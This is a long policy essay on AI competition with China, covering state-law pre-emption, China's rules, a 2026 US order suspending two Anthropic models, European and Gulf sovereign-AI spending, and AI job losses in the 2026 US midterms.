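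In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the industry group CCIA, estimated that pre-empting the states' differing AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or $56 billion a year, is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Since federal taxes take roughly 17% of economic output, annual output would have to be about $330 billion higher, or around 1%, to produce that revenue. This is a very large effect to expect from removing state laws, and it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. The estimate also does not cover how many months of its lead over China the US would lose because of the laws.

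### Abiri's three broken promises

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and deal with safety afterwards. He argues that all three of the promises they make are false.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws promise that extra speed will produce a lasting lead. Abiri answers that leads in AI disappear within months. On a website where users compare models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite far greater American investment. He attributes this to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. Even if the lead lasts longer than he expects, dropping the safety laws would add only days to it.

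Supporters also promise that removing rules will speed up innovation. Abiri replies that good rules can help companies move faster. American drug regulators took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let them charge fees and set them deadlines. In the decade to 2022, the median was 9.9 months. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision won approval 40% faster than usual.

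These examples do not quite prove the point. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, not with an absence of regulation, and the British regulator chose which start-ups to admit. Abiri himself gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the design of a rule matters more than whether one exists.

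Abiri argues that getting ahead without safeguards makes every country less secure, contrary to the last promise, because the dangerous abilities soon spread to others. Without rules on labelling, disclosure and liability, companies have little reason to stop their systems from producing disinformation. Within a few years, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Later, competing states might release systems that nobody can control.

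This is his most important argument, but American law can address only part of the problem. It can require an American developer to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, but it can't stop a foreign intelligence service from using an open-weight model made in China. State safety laws are most useful while American models are ahead, because the most dangerous abilities then appear first in models made by companies subject to American law.

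### Whether China deregulated

Sacks claimed in January 2025 that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies, and that China would obviously not do the same to its own. China's binding rules on generative AI had by then been in force for more than a year. They require developers to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments before offering services to the public, and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

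Beijing softened these rules to help its industry. Before issuing them in July 2023, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that developers could not realistically meet. Approvals later became routine, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. But China kept the system, and in September 2025 it began requiring labels on AI-generated content.

China therefore made regulation easier to comply with rather than removing it. This weakens both Sacks's claim and the "mutual" part of Abiri's title. Chinese developers also narrowed the gap while facing checks before release that American developers did not, although they might have moved faster without those checks. The comparison has limits because China's rules aim largely at political control and offer little assurance about catastrophic risks. Few of the leading Chinese developers had published any safety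 evaluations by 2025.

### The better case for one federal rule

Supporters of a single national standard have good arguments that do not depend on China. A frontier model is sold nationwide, so its developer will often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Legislators in California can then set policy for people in Texas who never voted for them. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and specialist testers that no state can match. Small companies would benefit most from one set of rules because they cannot afford lawyers in every state.

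A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify its order. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that such legislation is urgent because the government has already improvised a response to a frontier model, using powers Congress never designed for that purpose and giving the company no due process. Abiri's drug example also supports this side, since it suggests that companies move faster when they know the procedure and timetable in advance.

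These arguments support the FRONTIER Act much better than the ban of 2025, which would have removed state protections without replacing them. They also depend on Congress updating its rule as AI changes. States can act sooner, which is why many legislators want to keep their powers.

Trahan's floor would let them do so, but companies would still face different rules in different states. The floor would also create disputes about which law is stricter. Suppose the federal law required a detailed incident report within three days, and a state required a brief one within a day. A court might take years to decide whether the state's rule still applied, and a careful company would file both reports in the meantime.

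## European, Asian and Gulf programmes to reduce dependence on foreign AI

American decisions about AI also affect people abroad, who have no vote on them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and most users around the world lost access to both for almost three weeks. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf were already paying for sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure and models that a country controls itself, so that no foreign government or company can switch them off. The June order showed that their fear of being cut off was reasonable. It is less clear that they are buying the right protection, because the largest programmes pay for data centres full of American chips, but the order blocked access to models.

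### Why countries that cannot win still spend

Only the United States and China seek to dominate frontier AI, according to a Chatham House comparison of their AI strategies with those of 16 "middle powers" and the European Union (EU). The others are unlikely to lead, but they can still buy domestic capacity.

The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nolan adds that President Trump's tariffs and his demand for Greenland had already made Europe's reliance on America look like a weakness.

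Some governments worry at least as much about China. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how Taiwan spent $7.4 million on a language model called TAIDE, partly to give its people an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Building such an alternative is hard. When asked about National Day, another Taiwanese model gave the date of China's holiday instead of Taiwan's, probably because its training data included text from China.

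Governments also worry about who can read their data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data, even if they store it abroad. For example, if a French hospital keeps its records with an American cloud company in a data centre near Paris, US authorities could order the company to produce them. Keeping data in a domestic data centre gives no protection against this if an American company runs the centre. In a November 2025 white paper, the Canadian government warned of the same risk to data stored in Canada.

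### The order of 12 June 2026

A letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

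The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which limit help with cyberattacks. It replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would settle the matter.

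Before this order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

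On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the order after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

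### How governments reacted

European leaders sought both renewed access to American models and less dependence on them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that US export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to adopt its plans for technological independence quickly, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

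The G7 leaders met in France that week. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron was glad Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give trusted countries access to advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The scheme would cost far less than a data centre, but it would depend on American goodwill. Days earlier, Macron's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had argued that France could not rely on that goodwill (ICT Business, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*).

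Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive capacity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. This would spread the cost but make the participants depend on one another.

Several European politicians described the order as a "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The evidence supports him on intent, since the government was responding to a reported security flaw and Americans lost the models too. But losing its AI harms a hospital whether or not anyone intended the harm. The letter also sorted users by nationality and made no exception for allies, which created a security dilemma between friendly states.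 Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that treating allies as adversaries encourages them to do the same in return.

The practical harm was smaller than the political alarm suggested. Users who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model or to one from OpenAI, so for those weeks they lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. An order covering every American developer would be far more serious. A European data centre would not have restored Fable 5 in either case, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights. The useful protection against this kind of order is a second model that the user has already tested.

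### The European Union's gigafactories

The EU's programme began before the order. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promoted AI gigafactories (very large AI data centres) in a speech in September 2025. On 3 June 2026, nine days before Lutnick's letter, the Commission published a wider package with a target of €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

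The Commission has not confirmed where the €422 billion will come from, and its proposed buying rules are mild. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

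The gigafactories are the most concrete part of Europe's effort. On 30 July EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, invited companies to bid for up to seven of them (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). The plan is for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy. The Commission estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion (Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026)). Companies, researchers and public bodies would use the sites to train, adapt and run AI models.

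These sites would be large for Europe but small by American standards. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU, and that the seven would more than double the bloc's AI compute. Together they would hold at least 600,000 chips. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, they would need about 0.9 GW, compared with 56 GW for all data centres in the United States.

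The headline cost is €30 billion, or $34 billion at the exchange rate given by DW (2026), but very little of the European money is certain. If Rhodium Group's forecast is right, American companies will spend about $34 billion on AI infrastructure every 16 days in 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current EU budget | About €1 billion | Firm |
| Matching money from member states | About €1 billion | Expected |
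| Further public money | About €8 billion | Mostly depends on the next EU budget, from 2028 |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Depends on the bids |

Even if the member states match the EU's contribution in full, the first two rows cover only 7% of the total. Governments have not yet agreed on the next EU budget, so a company bidding in 2026 must decide whether to rely on promised funding that later negotiations could reduce.

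The public money will mostly go to buying computing time in advance. This makes it easier for a gigafactory's owner to borrow, because lenders know that it has at least one reliable customer. The public bears the risk that prices fall. If governments agree to pay €2 for an hour on one chip and the market price drops to €1, they will pay twice the market price. They also risk buying more time than researchers and start-ups want. China's underused data centres are a warning, although many have older chips and poor locations.

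Portugal's bid for a gigafactory in Sines would depend mostly on private money. The government is offering up to €200 million for computing time at the site, and EuroHPC would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Together they would provide up to €400 million, at most a tenth of what a gigafactory costs. The head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

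Progress has been slow. By July, 18 member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement (Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). In October, having received no bids, Brussels moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). Von der Leyen had described the response to an earlier call as "overwhelming", but expressing interest commits a company to much less than a binding offer does. The lack of early bids is only weak evidence of trouble, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In mid-November, for instance, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026)). EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early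 2027 and wants the gigafactories running within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028 if there are no delays.

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025. That is more than twice the headline cost of the EU's gigafactories, though South Korea's economy is about a tenth the size of the EU's. Chatham House reports that the programme's chief strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that Koreans would control every essential part of an AI system. The strategist also wants to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the contest between the United States and China.

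South Korea has a better chance of reducing its dependence on foreign AI than most countries because it makes advanced processors and much of the world's fast memory, which American AI chips need. A country that supplies something essential can also discourage others from cutting it off by threatening to retaliate. But South Korea still buys its leading AI chips from Nvidia, so complete independence is a distant goal.

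The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has cheap electricity and great public wealth, and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure. It chose to work closely with the United States. Abu Dhabi is to host Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster of data centres and OpenAI's first such project abroad. The cluster would use slightly more power than all seven European gigafactories combined.

Stargate UAE will give the country a lot of computing power but limited control. If Washington sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, OpenAI's models could become unavailable even though the buildings would remain in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's own Falcon models, which anyone can download, are a partial substitute, but Chavez reports that the UAE trained them on Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service.

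Saudi Arabia deals with both the United States and China. Its state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, invests heavily in Arabic models and stresses independence from American and Chinese products, while the government uses Huawei's cloud services. Because the Saudis have suppliers from both countries, neither country can cut off everything, but they have to worry about two governments.

### What the money buys

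American-designed chips would probably account for around half the cost of a European gigafactory. A site with 100,000 chips would spend $2.5 billion to $3 billion on them at $25,000 to $30,000 each, the price assumed earlier for Nvidia's H200, out of a total of about $5.7 billion (€5 billion). Newer chips would cost more. The Commission has signed letters of intent for supplies with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). TSMC makes most such chips in Taiwan, so a gigafactory would also leave Europe dependent on Taiwanese manufacturing.

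This objection to a reserve is weaker than it seems, because the chips already installed would keep working for years, as they would in a blockade of Taiwan, and Europe could use that time to look for other suppliers or negotiate. The objection is much stronger against the claim that gigafactories would let Europe compete at the frontier, because a competitor has to keep buying the newest chips.

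National models have received far less money than the data centres. Singapore gave its SEA-LION project, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, about $52 million, or about 1% of what a European gigafactory would cost. The Netherlands budgeted about $15 million for GPT-NL.

The first SEA-LION models had 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading public model of the time, had about 1.8 trillion and was trained on 13 times as much text. As Chavez reports, GPT-4 was much better overall, but SEA-LION was better at recognising the emotional tone of writing in Southeast Asian languages. A small national programme can therefore do something useful that a large foreign company neglects, but it is a poor way to replace that company's best model.

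Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION language model from scratch, but built the second on Meta's Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. This saved money and made the models dependent on American research. The dependence is fairly safe, because Singapore has its own copies, which the US government cannot order deleted. However, the US government could still discourage American companies from publishing better models, and Singapore's would then gradually fall behind.

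Nolan lists high energy prices and a shortage of capital among Europe's main obstacles. A site with 100,000 chips would use about 1.3 TWh of electricity a year. If power cost €60 more per megawatt-hour than in a competing country, the site would pay about €79 million more a year. A €5 billion gigafactory costs €1 billion a year when spread over five years, so the more expensive power would add about 8%. That might lead a commercial owner to build elsewhere, but for a government buying insurance, the number of chips matters much more than the price of power.

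Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the University of Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match American systems. She recommends smaller models that need less electricity, and alliances between like-minded countries. She argues that catching up may not be worth the expense if the best American models are only a few percentage points better. Her advice fits hospitals and tax offices better than cyber defence, where a small advantage in finding software flaws could decide whether an attack succeeds.

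### The case for a modest reserve

A government could buy enough computing capacity to keep essential services running if it lost access to foreign AI, without trying to match the most advanced systems. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which has 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips and was running by October 2024, gives a rough idea of the price. It cost about $100 million. The government paid 15%, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, paid the rest.

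Suppose a country buys three times as much capacity for $300 million and uses it for five years, which comes to $60 million a year before power and staff. Suppose also that losing all foreign AI would cost its public services $20 million a day. A complete cut-off lasting 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, would then cost $380 million. A reserve that prevented all of this loss would pay for itself if the chance of such a cut-off were at least 16% a year. If researchers and companies paid half of the $60 million annual cost in normal times, 8% would be enough.

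The June order is weak evidence that the risk is so high, because it affected two models from one company and left close substitutes available. But a dispute that lasted six months would make the reserve worth about ten times as much. The need for a reserve will also grow as public services rely more on AI. A government that uses AI to run a hospital's schedule cannot wait three weeks, as it could if it used AI mainly to draft letters.

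Besides chips, the country would need its own copy of a good model, staff who can run it, and software that works without the usual supplier. The model could be the cheapest part, since companies publish many open-weight models for free. The most capable of these are Chinese, so a government that distrusts Beijing would have to test one carefully or accept a weaker alternative. It should also rehearse switching to its own model.

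This kind of reserve suits the threat better than a promise to match America in the distant future. It would also be easier to afford, because €2 billion, roughly the public money expected for the gigafactories, would pay for more than 20 systems like Gefion. But a modest reserve would not satisfy European politicians who want a say in how frontier AI develops. Chavez notes that countries with their own models may have more influence over international rules, but the leading developers may largely ignore a country whose model is far behind.

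### Growth and jobs

Governments find it hard to win voters' support for AI programmes that only insure against dependence on other countries, so they usually promise growth as well. Von der Leyen said that European AI would "help power our industries and our societies", and EuroHPC emphasises help for start-ups and smaller companies. Canada presents public supercomputers as a source of economic growth, while Japan hopes AI will raise productivity as its workforce shrinks. South Korea's strategist emphasised independence more. Saudi Arabia promises to become a global AI leader by 2030 and to attract at least $20 billion of investment, and the UAE uses its position between the great powers to win projects such as Stargate.

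It is too early to judge whether the largest of these programmes will deliver the promised benefits. No gigafactory will open before 2028. Construction would create some jobs sooner, but if half of the €30 billion pays for imported chips, only €15 billion would add to European output over several years. That is less than 0.1% of the about €18 trillion that the EU's economy produces in a single year. Data centres also need few permanent workers. Any large benefit would have to come from companies using the computing time to develop products they could not otherwise have made.

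Germany's AI strategy is an earlier but imperfect test. The government published it in 2018 and backed it with a €5 billion federal package, aiming to turn the country's industrial strengths into AI "Made in Germany". Eight years later, Nolan could name only one European company near the frontier, France's Mistral, whose models lag behind American ones. German manufacturers may still have gained from using AI, which was a large part of the aim. To show that the strategy helped, the government would have to compare companies that received support with similar ones that did not. The EU could prepare for such a comparison of its gigafactories now by recording which start-ups apply for computing time and what happens to those it rejects.

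## Job losses and the 2026 American elections

Governments that pay for AI usually promise new jobs, but many American workers fear that AI will take the ones they have. A government that fears China wants companies to adopt AI quickly, while workers who expect to lose their jobs to it want adoption to slow down, or at least want help with the loss. If a company can run its customer service with 70 people instead of 100, output per worker rises by 43% and the economy looks stronger against its rival, but 30 people have to find other work.

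This conflict reached voters in the congressional elections of November 2026. President Trump had defended fast AI development as the way to beat China, and his party lost both the House and the Senate. Voters had many other complaints, which weakens the defeat as evidence of their views on AI.

### The evidence on jobs

The best-known studies, from 2025, found losses among young workers in some occupations but little or no effect on workers as a whole. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison allowed for changes that affected a whole company, such as a bad year. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

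Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet spread.

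These results can all be true. If the young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about a quarter of 1%. But the studies cover the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, and voters in 2026 were worried about what would come next. Payroll records cannot yet confirm or refute those fears. For example, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

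### What people choose when the question mentions China

In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. Support for slowing down is weaker when a question mentions a drawback, especially losing to a rival.

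The table compares four ways of asking. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents AP-NORC's results. Gallup asked its question in 2025 for a think tank focused on technological competition.

| Poll | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
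|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation, with no mention of China | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Gallup, 2025 | Safety rules with slower development, or faster development with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce risk, but perhaps falling behind | Roughly split |
| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | How important each goal is, one at a time | About 80% for protecting workers, just under half for competing with China |

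Respondents could choose "safety" over "innovation" without giving anything up, so the 76% is a poor guide to what they would sacrifice. Gallup's question is better because it specified that safety would mean slower development, and most people still chose safety. Politico's respondents were much less willing to risk falling behind, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters cared most about keeping the lead.

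But "falling behind" overstates what the United States would lose in a short slowdown. Six months at half speed would take only about three months off the American lead, even if China continued at full speed. None of these polls included that option. Americans also disagree about which country is ahead. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, reports a Pew survey in which more than a third named China. Someone who believes China is ahead will take a question about slowing down to mean falling further behind.

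The AP-NORC figures come closest to comparing how much the public cares about jobs and about competing with China. People seem to care more about workers, but respondents could call every goal important, so nobody had to accept losing to China to save jobs.

### Proposals to protect workers

Competition with China is a good argument against a worker-protection policy only if the policy slows the adoption of AI. Most of the main proposals would barely slow it.

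In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. The reports would cost companies little, but they might be unreliable, because a company can blame AI to impress investors or hide AI's role to avoid public anger. New York added a question about automation to its layoff forms in 2025, and reportedly no company answered yes for most of the first year.

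A tax on automation could slow AI adoption. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a "robot tax" on large companies in an October 2025 report, which warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. His staff used ChatGPT to produce that estimate, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The tax's effect would depend on its size. Suppose a worker costs $65,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $50,000. With a $10,000 tax on the software, the company would still save $5,000 by automating. With a $20,000 tax, keeping the worker would be $5,000 cheaper.

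A Chinese competitor that paid no such tax would then adopt the software first. If Jeffrey Ding is right that adoption matters most, this would be a serious disadvantage. However, Daron Acemoglu and other economists have calculated that the United States already taxes labour far more heavily than equipment and software. A small automation tax might therefore remove an existing tax incentive to replace people, and companies would still adopt AI wherever it was clearly better.

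Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Congress created a small version in 2002 for people over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, so someone who went from $48,000 to $40,000 received $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra taxes they paid covered the programme's cost. The government stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022.

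If a million people a year lost their jobs to AI and each received the full $10,000, the scheme would cost $10 billion for each year's group. That is a little over 1% of the forecast spending on American AI infrastructure in 2026. The scheme doesn't discourage companies from using AI, but it also doesn't help people who don't find a new job.

Retraining is the easiest policy to reconcile with an AI race, and the White House included it in its July 2025 plan to win that race. But retraining has a weaker record: a large randomized federal experiment found that access to training money did little for job seekers' earnings over the next two and a half years. Retraining in response to AI is also harder to plan, because nobody knows which occupations will be safe.

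Both sides bring up China in these disputes, but usually to argue about regulation as a whole. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the claim that regulation helps China among the core beliefs of the industry's political donors. A politician can fear China and still want to protect workers, as Hawley does. In January 2025 he proposed cutting off almost all AI trade with China. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, disagrees with the donors. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she calls the China argument "debunked" because California has regulated frontier AI since January and is still home to many of the best companies. Eleven months is too short to prove that, and companies have other reasons to stay in California. The small cost of complying with the law is better evidence for her view.

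### What candidates said and what the money bought

Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI job losses, electricity bills and the safety of children who use chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Opposition to AI had already brought together unlikely allies, such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser (Janssen, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, 2026). *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

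Trump kept to the argument about China. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that in September he played down worries about AI and insisted that the United States had to win the race. At that point the issue did not obviously hurt his party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI.

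Much of the political money came through super PACs, groups that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, the industry's campaign fund, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. In these races, Gage counts $27.9 million of spending on the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules.

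Their largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores, one of the industry's best-known critics, lost, but the industry did not gain an ally in Congress because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

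In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Almost half, $4.8 million, went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that industry groups were changing tactics before election day in response to the backlash.

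The other side did better. Gage reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. But Public First's spending on Bores alone was about a third of the $44.4 million, and a perfect record in a landslide is less impressive if the candidates they opposed were already vulnerable.

One widely quoted total for AI and cryptocurrency money in the election is $250 million, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that about $170 million of it came from crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these industries backed had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. Because most of the money came from crypto, those losses are a poor measure of how voters feel about AI.

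### Why AI probably decided few votes

WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar claim about data centres.

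Poll results seem to conflict on how much AI data centres mattered to voters, mostly because the questions differed. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. A voter can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors, so someone angry about electricity bills might name the cost of living as the most important issue and still call data centres a major factor.

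Voting patterns suggest a smaller effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area but still chose Republican candidates. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more likely to raise the subject.

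Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. Of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost, 13 had records Newsweek classed as favourable to AI. This would be stronger evidence if Newsweek had compared them with the Republicans who won, since the average Republican in Congress also leaned towards supporting data centres. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If AI had decided many votes, those backed by the safety network should have done noticeably better.

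Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that it probably influenced opinions on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. A stronger test would compare how votes moved in similar districts with and without a planned data centre or large AI layoffs.

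The election may still change AI policy a great deal. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that is tougher than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing of the most powerful models. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need the votes of five Republican senators to reach 60, and then Trump's signature. Fear of China will remain part of the debate, but Democrats are likely to use it differently. WilmerHale expects them to ask officials why they approved chip sales to China, and to scrutinize companies that host Chinese open-weight models more closely.

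### Stability as national strength

Anthropic's May 2026 paper names "resilience" as one of four fronts in the competition with China, alongside model quality, adoption at home and distribution abroad. It defines resilience as the ability to "sustain political stability through the economic transition". On this view, spending money to help displaced workers can also help protect the lead over China. If people lose their jobs and get no help, they may vote to restrict AI, which would slow its adoption and result in fewer data centres.

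The election gives this argument some support. Voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures, and Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. If even a quarter of the affected capacity were lost for good, that would do far more damage to domestic capacity than the state safety laws that the industry had fought. However, voters objected to data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so wage insurance would not have won them over.

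Trade with China provides evidence over a longer period. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese imports cost the United States 2 million to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The country gained cheaper goods but gave little help to people who lost their jobs. Autor and other economists later found that the places most exposed to these imports had moved towards Republican presidential candidates. Both parties eventually turned against free trade. Better compensation might have prevented some of this, but many people wanted their old work and their town's factory back more than they wanted a payment.

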